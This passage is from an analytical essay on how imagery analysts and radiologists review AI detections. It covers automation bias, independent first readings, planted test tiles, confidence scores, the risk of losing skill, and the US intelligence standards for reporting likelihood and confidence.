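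The obvious remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Chappidi, 2022) tested this in radiology. Participants who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first did not lengthen the task.

Having analysts answer before they see the software's label seems to reduce automation bias partly by making them more stubborn. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but one comparison found no significant difference in overall accuracy. An agency can offset the stubbornness by automatically sending a tile to someone else whenever the analyst's first answer differs from the software's label. It shouldn't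 rely on analysts to ask for a second review.

If the system stores each analyst's answer before and after they see the software's label, the agency can count how often analysts changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

German breast screening used a version of this method on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a viewer that gave no warning about suspicious examinations until the radiologist had given an opinion. If the radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers found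 in the group.

A late alert can therefore help reviewers correct many misses. The study doesn't show that a late alert works better than an early one, because no group saw the alerts first. The radiologists' judgments also weren't fully independent, because the viewer had already tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal".

An imagery analyst faces a similar problem. If the queue contains only the 288 marked tiles, the analyst knows that the software detected something in each one, even if the boxes and labels are hidden.

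### A second reader

In the German programme's standard procedure, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, it goes to a meeting for discussion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied a less independent arrangement, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks. The first reader was either a radiologist or AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, giving 1,760 readings of single breasts.

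The second readers removed 193 of the 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of the 52 misses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found and added 55 false alarms. Of the 45 cancers missed in the final result, both readers had missed 32. As in the Israeli and Sandia experiments, people were better at rejecting a wrong mark than at finding something left unmarked.

They also removed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign lumps. The equivalent in imagery would be an analyst who easily rejects a roof labelled as an aircraft but accepts a bomber labelled as a transport aircraft.

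In half of the cases, the second readers knew whether the first reader was AI or a person. When they knew it was AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. The reported statistics fit 84 and 60 corrections out of 440 readings each, so these are shares of all readings, including those with nothing to correct. Telling reviewers where a mark came from takes almost no effort, so an agency should do it. But the second readers' greater suspicion of AI did not make up for its weaker first readings. Final accuracy was 80.8% when AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

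All the second readers in this experiment could see the first reader's marks, so the experiment can't show how much hiding them would help. The argument for hiding them is based on the arithmetic and the evidence about anchoring.

The agency also has to decide which tiles the second reader gets. Reviewing only the 96 or so that the first analyst confirmed takes about 48 minutes at 30 seconds each. But then the second reader can't recover the 13 or 14 real aircraft that the first analyst rejected, and knows that a colleague has already confirmed every tile. Adding some rejected tiles, starting with those that have the highest scores, helps with both problems.

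Software can act as an independent reader instead of an adviser. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to the discussion meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, one radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, or more. This arrangement avoids anchoring at the first reading, but a person has to read every image, which is feasible for a few important airfields but not for a whole region.

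### Searching tiles that the software left blank

Checking the software's detections, however carefully, can't recover any of the ten aircraft it missed. Someone also has to look at unmarked tiles, preferably without knowing they are unmarked. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The drop is large, although the experiment was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors.

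Nine of the ten missed aircraft in the invented case are on the 800 unmarked paved tiles. If analysts behaved like those radiologists, they would find about six of the nine when searching without the software and three or four when they could see that it had marked nothing.

Such searches take a lot of time. In the German study, radiologists using the viewer still read the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among them. At the reported average of 39 seconds per reading, that is about 84 hours of reading for each cancer found. The true number of cancers was probably higher, since radiologists who had seen the "normal" tag may have missed some. As with an audit, the agency should favour paved tiles, along with conditions such as snow where the software is known to be weak.

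One way to organise the search is to mix 212 unmarked paved tiles with the 288 marked ones and show all 500 without boxes or labels. The software's marks appear only after the analyst has recorded any aircraft. At 30 seconds a tile, this takes a little over four hours instead of two and a half. It makes the analyst's first judgment independent of the software, because a tile's presence in the queue no longer shows that the software marked it. The work is also more tedious, because aircraft appear in about 18% of the tiles instead of 31%.

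### Known test items

The agency can also plant tiles whose contents it already knows. Some airport X-ray machines similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. If the guard reports the weapon, the machine displays a message that it was a test.

Supervisors can use a small number of test tiles to identify analysts who accept labels without looking. Suppose the agency adds 20 known false alarms to the queue. An analyst who looks at every tile should wrongly confirm about two of them, and one who accepts half the labels unseen should confirm about 11. If a supervisor follows up whenever someone confirms six or more, they will needlessly follow up on the careful analyst about 1% of the time and miss the careless one less than 1% of the time.

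Testing only with false alarms would encourage analysts to reject everything. The tests also need to include real aircraft with correct labels, bombers labelled as transports, and unmarked tiles that contain an aircraft. The items have to be new to the analyst and as hard as the real work. A test that only checks whether analysts are paying attention is too easy. In one experiment on parole decisions, all the participants passed checks that told them which answer to give, but their decisions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

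The serious risk is that a planted aircraft will reach a map or a training set, and the agency will have recorded a deployment that does not exist. The system therefore has to remove test items automatically before anyone can use the results.

### Showing or hiding scores

The software's confidence scores should help analysts decide where to look most closely. Inside Precision Medicine's report on the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues mentions displaying such scores as one possible safeguard against automation bias, but the experiment did not test it.

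Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested the effect of showing AI confidence scores to 28 health professionals who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The AI was right 81% of the time. When it showed a score below 90%, participants agreed with it less and took longer, as a designer would hope. The researchers also conclude that high scores led to over-reliance, because accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with no score, a statistically significant drop.

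That conclusion is doubtful because the same table reports a much larger drop for low scores, 8.7 points, as far from significant. The two significance values may have been swapped. If so, the study found no clear harm from high scores, and the result for low scores may only mean that people did worse on images that were hard for the AI too. Every participant also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

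A sensible compromise is to use scores to choose which tiles go into the queue, but to show the analyst each tile's score only after they have answered. The queue shouldn't run from the highest score to the lowest, because analysts could then estimate a tile's score from its position.

### Alternatives and explanations

If the software lists its two best labels, an analyst might be less likely to fix on the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's top two answers on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy on the 46 questions the AI got right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong, where people needed help most. A second label may still help an analyst see what to rule out, but this result is a reason not to expect much from it.

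The same paper reports a test in which each question was split into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers. The lopsided pattern did not appear. For an imagery analyst, this would mean measuring the wingspan, counting the engines and describing the tail instead of answering "Is this an Il-76?" The method is slower, but the analyst's answers can contradict the software without the analyst setting out to disagree with it.

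Explanations of the software's predictions have a mixed record. Sánchez points out that most are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation can so raise trust without helping anyone spot an error. In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate.

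An explanation is most useful when an analyst can check it against the image. It takes seconds to check "wingspan 50 metres, four engines". A coloured patch over the fuselage shows which part of the image the software used, but not whether that part supports the label.

### Training

In 2024, NGA began training people to use AI responsibly. It held pilot classes in April and May for people who write or use software for analysing imagery, with separate material for each group. Those who take the certification sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. Novelly (2026), in *Want to join NGA?*, reports that current staff are also getting new training.

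General knowledge of AI probably isn't enough for reviewers to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI. Half of them received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

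More specific preparation looks promising. Before the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers spent 30 minutes on ten practice cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors. In the experiment, their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person. This experiment also had no group without the preparation, so the difference may have other causes, such as a general distrust of AI.

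A one-page summary for imagery analysts would list the share of objects the software detects on snow, its usual false alarms and the aircraft types it confuses. Practice should include wrong labels, with the right answer shown soon afterwards, because in ordinary work an analyst may never learn that a label was wrong. Years of experience with a detector therefore don't necessarily teach an analyst when to doubt it.

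### Limits on pace

Careful review may take more time than a busy unit allows. If a commander wants all 288 tiles within an hour, the analyst has 12.5 seconds for each. Time pressure may also make anchoring more harmful, as the experiment with pathologists suggested.

In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those that set off an alert. Part of the difference must come from the images, since those tagged as normal were easier. The study can't separate the effect of easier images from the effect of seeing the tag, and it doesn't show how much time a reader needs to avoid errors.

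*From Evidence to Decision* describes a design that makes people wait 30 seconds before the AI's answer appears. For 288 tiles, the waits total 2.4 hours, which is how long the review should take anyway, so they add no time if analysts use them to examine the images. The waits don't help if analysts do something else, so a forced wait works best when the analyst also has to record an answer.

Limiting the number of tiles per shift is safer than setting a minimum time for each, because a clear image may need only five seconds. Supervisors can still use the timing records to spot rushed reviews, since an analyst who confirms forty aircraft labels in a row at two seconds each has probably not measured the wings.

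### Whether software or analysts should look first

Pierson wants detection by software to be the standard first step, with manual scanning reserved for cases that demand it and "justified as such". People would then spend their time on meaning, intent and consequences. Pierson attributes the slow change partly to agencies training and rewarding analysts for their own judgment and not for supervising software.

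The best argument for having analysts work from the software's detections is that most images will otherwise get no attention. An analyst with time for 1,000 random tiles would find eight or nine aircraft. The same analyst would check the software's 288 detections in less than a third of the time and confirm about 76 aircraft, a difference that searching the random tiles more carefully could not make up.

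The best argument on the other side comes from Arthur, Ayers and two colleagues (three NGA employees and one from the research organisation MITRE) in their 2020 article *Human-On-The-Loop*. They welcome software that reports where objects are, but argue that analysts became experts by constantly and systematically viewing the areas they cover. An analyst who views less imagery will become less sensitive to faint signs that matter, many of which have no category in the software. The analyst will then be worse at the one task the software can't do, and less able to notice when the software fails.

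Arthur and colleagues support this by comparison with London taxi drivers and navigation apps, but give no measurements of analysts. The closest direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search live video of the bowel for growths and AI can mark the growths on screen.

In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in patients between the two periods could explain some of the drop.

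A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before a period with AI, 31.5% during it and 30.0% after it. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding one after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

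The Norwegian result is reassuring but may not be conclusive. The AI had no significant effect on the experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. An analyst who stops scanning altogether loses far more practice than a doctor who still watches the whole video.

Pierson's default is right for wide searches that would not happen without software, but it is a poor rule for the few sites where a miss would do the most harm. For those sites, an analyst should look at the whole image before seeing the software's marks, and the agency should count that time as training as well as search. Looking through one airfield image of 60 tiles takes half an hour. Pierson's rule allows such exceptions, but if analysts have to justify each one, a busy unit will probably stop making them.

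### Evidence from breast screening

Pierson cites radiology as a model for intelligence agencies, and breast screening provides unusually good evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious places.

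Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The researchers measured misses by following the women after screening. They counted a cancer as missed if it came to light within two years, before the next screening. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 came to light afterwards, so screening caught 80.5% of the total. In the other group, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76.

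Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have taken more than two years to appear, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so the evidence for better detection is stronger than the evidence for benefit to patients.

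The German study also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. Its radiologists chose when to use the software and tended to use it on easier examinations. The researchers adjusted for this, but a randomised trial is stronger evidence.

An agency can take some encouragement from this. Cancer is about as rare in screening as aircraft are in the invented search, and the trial tested people and software working together under real conditions. But several features of the trial have no equivalent in imagery analysis:

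- At least one radiologist read every examination, including those that the AI rated low-risk. In the invented search, nobody looks at most of the unmarked tiles.
- The comparison group had two radiologists for each examination. Much satellite imagery gets no human reader, so software may add more there than it did in Sweden, even if it is less accurate.
- Biopsies and two years of follow-up established who had cancer. An agency may never learn that it missed an aircraft.
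- Mammograms follow a standard procedure, with fixed views of the same part of the body. Satellite images vary in angle, season, sensor and background.
- Tumours don't put up camouflage nets or inflate decoys.

Software can behave differently in a new place, even with standard images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's system at 12 British sites, where the threshold had to be reset because the live data differed too much from the earlier test data.

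The Swedish result also applies to the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the marks on the images, the choice of which examinations got two readers, or both. An agency that copied only the marks would be guessing that they produced the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* similarly warns against averaging the results of the main trials of AI screening, because they tested different ways of using it.

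### Whether review reduces bias or adds its own

Reviewing detections can reduce a bias in false alarms, because people can reject the software's false marks on snow. It can't reduce a bias in misses, and it may make that bias worse. In the agency's test, the detector found 95% of aircraft on concrete and 60% of those on snow. Suppose that analysts recognise 90% of the marked aircraft on concrete but only 70% of those on snow, where the outlines are harder to see. After review, 86% of all the aircraft on concrete and 42% of those on snow would remain marked, widening the gap from 35 percentage points to about 44.

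People working with software can also do worse than the software alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't know when to accept its answers. These were open-ended diagnoses, and AI has helped people more in tasks like mammography, where the software points to a place they can inspect. An analyst checking a box around an aircraft has a task like mammography, while one reading a model's account of what a unit is doing has a task closer to open-ended diagnosis.

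Reviewers who see one case at a time may be unable to notice a bias. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Another audit found that a widely used program underestimated how ill Black patients were because it treated past spending on care as a measure of illness. Sánchez uses both cases to argue that doctors can't judge a program's errors across a population from individual patients. For the same reason, an analyst may correct a dozen wrong labels from one region without noticing that the software does badly there, so somebody has to total the corrections by region, sensor and terrain.

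*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about a system's bias makes their own decisions fairer. The experiment asked 48 people without legal training to grant or refuse parole to invented candidates based on real criminal records. Each person made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The advice was simulated and was right half the time.

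The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. Both gaps were smallest with the chart, and they conclude that it made decisions fairer. But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap based on fewer decisions is larger by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time, with no bias at all, would still show these average gaps:

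| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap, race | Reported gap, sex | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | about 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | about 20 points |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | about 14 points |

The reported gaps are no larger than those chance would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate. The gap between men and women shrank as much as the racial one, although the chart covered only ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. Their results still look like those of unbiased guesswork, so the results don't show that the chart reduced bias, or that there was much bias to reduce. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and the chart did not significantly change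 how often people followed the AI.

An agency testing its own review would need the same number of image tiles in each condition. Analysts could label 100 aircraft on snow and 100 on concrete without the software, and a matched set with it. If their error rates on snow and concrete differ more with the software than without it, the review is passing on the software's bias or adding to it.

### What official rules ask of reviewers

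US intelligence analysts are personally responsible for their judgments, but there is little official guidance on how they should check software. In January 2026, Pierson described American doctrine as limited on confidence scores, uncertainty, record-keeping for audits and cooperation between people and machines. According to Pierson, the existing requirements concern the material and the result. Imagery used in finished analysis has to meet standards for origin, consistency and reliability, and software used to choose targets has to be shown to work across sensors, conditions and time. Pierson cites the intelligence community's analytic standards of 2015, which are two years older than Project Maven.

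NGA's accreditation programme covers the model but not how analysts review its labels, so a unit could use an accredited detector and still let one tired person confirm 288 labels in ten minutes.

Pierson argues that without clear doctrine, organisations fall back on manual review, and wants written guidance so that organisations can rely on software where it has proved trustworthy. The same guidance would protect analysts. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong AI recommendation and for ignoring a right one. The medical ethicist Daniel Sokol advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's answer beyond the fact that the AI gave it.

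Until such guidance exists, a unit can write its own one-page rule. The rule should specify whether analysts give their own answer before they see the software's label, which tiles get a second reader, how many unmarked tiles someone searches, and how many tiles one person may review in a shift. It should also name the person who may suspend it in an emergency and require a note on every label that went out unchecked.

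## Turning a checked label into a reported judgment

One of the 288 marked tiles shows an aircraft on the parking area of a northern military airfield. The software labelled it "transport aircraft, 0.79", and an analyst has confirmed the label. A policymaker wants to know whether a military unit is moving in. The confirmed label isn't enough to establish that, so the analyst has several more checks to make before writing anything.

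### Checking the image and the aircraft

The analyst first records the date of the image, because the detector would give the same label to an image from last year. Metadata usually records the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If an airfield is nine hours ahead of UTC, an image stamped 22:30 was taken at 7:30 the next morning local time, which matters if the report will say that the aircraft arrived overnight. Some commercial products are mosaics of images from different days, so two ends of one runway may have different dates. The analyst then notes the sensor, the pixel size, the viewing angle and anything that hides part of the scene.

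Next, the analyst writes down the visible features that support the label. An Il-76 has a wingspan of about 50 metres, a length of about 47 metres, four engines under swept wings and a tailplane on top of the fin. The American C-17 has the same general layout and nearly the same wingspan, but is about 53 metres long. With 30-centimetre pixels, an error of two pixels at each end adds up to 1.2 metres, so the analyst can tell the two types apart by length but not by wingspan. If snow hides the nose, the analyst may have to report only a "large four-engined transport".

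The notes should also list features that the analyst looked for but could not see, as there will often be some. *In the Face of Ambiguity* (Wolfberg, 2023) studied 26 intelligence analysts and found ambiguity throughout the work of those who rely on imagery.

### Other explanations for the same picture

An object that looks exactly like an Il-76 may still not be a military transport that has just flown in.

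- It may be a retired airframe, kept for spare parts or training. Missing engines or undisturbed snow all round it would point that way.
- It may be a decoy. A good one can fool both the detector and the analyst, but it probably has no wheel tracks leading from the runway, and it may look wrong in a radar or infrared image.
- It may be an Il-78 tanker, whose refuelling equipment is small and easy to miss from above.
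- It may belong to a cargo airline, since civilian operators fly the Il-76 too.

Earlier images can often rule out the retired airframe. If the aircraft stands in the same spot in every image since spring, nothing has arrived. The analyst should open those images and not rely on the software's record of them, because an "arrival" in that record may just be the first day the software detected the aircraft. In the agency's test, the detector missed 40% of aircraft on snow. It could miss the same aircraft in three snowy images in a row close to 40% of the time, since the aircraft would be the same and the snow similar in each. If the misses were independent, the figure would be only 6%.

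### A source that could have disagreed

The value of a second source depends on whether it could have given a different answer. Suppose that labels confirmed by a careful analyst are right 79% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, which gives odds of about 3.8 to 1. (The match with the score of 0.79 is a coincidence.) The analyst then finds a flight-tracking record of a large transport landing there the night before. If such records turn up for 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, the record multiplies the odds by nine, to about 34 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

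The second source might instead be a report from another unit, written after someone there saw an aircraft symbol on a shared map. If the symbol came from the same detection, the report would exist whether or not the label was right, so the odds stay at 3.8 to 1 even though the file now appears to hold two sources. Such circular reporting is an obvious risk with software, because one detection can feed a map, an alert and a written summary within minutes. Running the same detector on a second image adds some evidence, but less than an independent source would, because the detector will often repeat its mistake.

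Good second sources are a radar image that a person interprets, an intercepted message or a witness on the ground. A missing flight record proves little, because military crews can switch off the transponder that broadcasts their aircraft's position.

In an exercise for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) gave 16 senior British officials fictitious assessments based on AI. The officials trusted the AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret themselves.

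### Structured techniques

Structured analytic techniques are written procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each explanation. The analyst favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

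| Evidence | Military transport | Retired airframe | Decoy | Civil cargo flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and length of an Il-76 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Software label, 0.79 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Military trucks alongside | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Space empty the previous afternoon | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Record of a landing overnight | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |

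The label fits every explanation, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The trucks could be collecting spare parts, dressing up a decoy or unloading a chartered airliner, even though they might tempt an analyst to write "deployment". The last two rows are strong evidence against a retired airframe, and the landing record is evidence against a decoy. A civil cargo flight is still possible, so the analyst still can't state who operates the aircraft.

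The table also shows a weakness of the method. Military trucks are probably more common beside military transports than beside civil ones, so seeing them is some evidence for the first column, but the entry "fits" doesn't show this difference.

There is little experimental evidence that the technique makes analysts more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts on a problem with a known statistical answer. Those trained to use the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method. In a related paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported that the trained analysts did not follow every step and that the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found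 in an experiment that the technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

Defenders of structured methods also cite benefits other than accuracy. An essay in The Cipher Brief credits the methods with getting analysts to "show their work", manage uncertainty and give decision-makers more confidence in the conclusions. A written table does let a colleague find the weak step in the reasoning, but greater confidence among readers is a benefit only if the conclusions are sound.

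The 2018 task supplied the possible answers in advance, whereas an analyst at work has to think of them. Defenders of the table could also argue that it may be most useful for getting analysts to write down possibilities they might otherwise miss, such as "retired airframe". That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It seems sensible to use the table as a checklist and a record, and not to turn the number of conflicts into a probability.

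In the 2018 study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%. A unit can copy this with little effort by asking a few colleagues for separate estimates before anyone discusses the case.

### The US standard for analytic writing

American analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Later amendments concern annual training and the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of words:

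| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

An analyst who mixes the two sets of terms has to add a note explaining that they express the same probability. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a different scale for British analysts, in which "likely" runs from about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" from about 80% to 90%. A probability of 79% is therefore "likely" on the American scale but falls between the two British ranges, closer to "highly likely".

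Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how well founded a judgment is. Under Directive 203, it can rest on the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. If good records show that half the transports landing at this airfield over ten years brought troops, an analyst can have high confidence that the next one has a roughly even chance of bringing them. The directive bans stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

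Sherman Kent, an early leader of CIA analysis, made a related distinction in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), using an airfield as the example. The briefer first reports that the airfield exists, then judges from strong evidence that it is "almost certainly" military. Finally, the briefer estimates whether the country will lengthen the runways, with almost no evidence and possibly before the country's leaders have decided. An analyst reporting on the aircraft in the parking area likewise needs to separate what the image shows, what the aircraft is and why it is there.

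Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They also have to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. Their description of a source can cover its age, its completeness, the technical details of its collection and possible deception, so they can note that an image is from last year or that an object in it may be an inflatable decoy. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires citations and descriptions of the sources in the product itself.

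Analysts may follow the rules loosely in practice. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale. After sitting through debates over "likely" versus "very likely", the writer wants to replace the scale's seven bands with four broad ones. The calibration test gives this complaint some support, because 80 correct labels out of 100 were compatible with a true rate from 71% to 87%, a range that straddles the two terms. However, some estimates would also straddle the boundaries between four bands.

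### Why 0.79 is neither "79% likely" nor "high confidence"

A score of 79% falls inside the official range for "likely", but an analyst can treat it as a probability only if calibration has shown that labels with that score are right 79% of the time on comparable imagery. Even then, adding "tanker" to the software's list of categories would cut the score to 0.44, and an analyst who copied scores into the report would change "likely" to "unlikely" even though nothing had changed at the airfield.

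The score is also out of date by this stage, because it is based on one patch of pixels and the analyst has since measured the aircraft, compared earlier images and found a flight record.

Above all, the score concerns a different statement. The policymaker is asking about a deployment, which requires several things to be true. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that a transport is really there at 97%. If it is, there is an 85% chance that the military is operating it, and if so, a 65% chance that it is supporting a deployment and not, say, delivering flood relief. Multiplying these gives

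$$0.97 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 = 0.54$$

The right term is "roughly even chance". The last two figures are the analyst's own estimates, so a better detector would not make them more accurate. The product covers only deployments that involve this aircraft, so the overall chance that a unit is arriving could be higher.

Reporting a high software score as "high confidence" is also wrong. Analytic confidence depends on whether there is a second source, how old the image is and whether the owner builds decoys, and the score doesn't take these into account. An analyst could still have low confidence in a label that scored 0.99 if it came from a single old image.

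Here is a poor sentence of the kind that results:

> AI analysis confirms with high confidence (79%) that a Russian transport unit has deployed to the airfield.

It presents a score as both a probability and a confidence level, and treats one aircraft as a unit. It has no date and no source, and "confirms" suggests a check that the software did not make. A corrected version takes more space:

> A satellite image from 07:40 local time on 12 January shows an aircraft that matches an Il-76 transport in length, wingspan and tail shape. Its parking space was empty the previous afternoon, and a flight-tracking record shows a large transport landing overnight. We judge there is a roughly even chance that the aircraft is supporting a military deployment. This assumes that the flight record refers to the same aircraft. A chartered cargo flight would look similar. We have low confidence in this judgment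 because we have not identified the operator or seen any cargo. We would raise our estimate if more transports arrived. Detection software marked the aircraft, and an analyst identified it from the image.

The score does not appear. It belongs in the working file, with the software version and the threshold, where a reviewer can find it.

### Marking products made by software

By June 2025, NGA was circulating some products that no person had worked on. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency frames them with a template bearing the words "machine-generated GEOINT". A matrix on the template shows whether software interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. The software fills in these details itself. NGA would not release a picture of the template, so outsiders can't judge how clear it is. Whitworth said commanders and the president need to know what the software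 did so they can ask further questions. He also said that for targeting, warnings and safe navigation, a person may need to double-check the model.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires all US intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. It allows exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

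The Il-76 report is a harder case than a product made entirely by software. An analyst wrote every word, but saw the detector's label before deciding and might never have opened the tile without the detector. Given the evidence on anchoring, it would be reasonable to count that as substantial influence. The directive's policy text does not define the phrase, so two units could treat the same report differently.

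Analysts and officials also disagree about how much to tell the reader. Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 British analysts and officials, who generally thought that most finished reports need only state that AI played a part. One worried that too much detail could lead readers to give the tool extra weight. Some officials in the exercise wanted to know how developers had trained and tested the system, while another felt unable to decide because they knew so little about AI. The researchers suggest keeping the main text plain and providing technical details on request. For a detection, one sentence on who or what found the object and who identified it is more informative than "produced with AI".

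### Guidance on handling scores

ETO's *2024 NDAA, Section 7510* summarises a provision in the annual defence act that required the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress on AI tools. The briefing had to address whether existing directives for analysts explain well enough how to use, document and disclose these tools. Directive 203 does not mention AI.

A new citation standard for public and commercial information followed on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it includes instructions for citing classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research's explanation of the standard compares an AI tool to a human source, whose reliability and limits the reader needs to know. For computer vision, relevant details include the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold.

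When a report cites an accuracy rate for the Il-76 label, the reader needs the detector's precision at similar airfields in similar conditions, rather than its overall recall of 90%. The standard covers commercial satellite images but was not written for images from the government's own satellites.

Directive 505, issued in January 2025, requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow the rules on analysis and sourcing. Pierson's complaint a year later about limited doctrine on confidence scores is consistent with these documents, which cover citing, disclosing and overseeing AI. An analyst with a score of 0.79 still has no official method for deciding how it should affect a likelihood or a confidence level.

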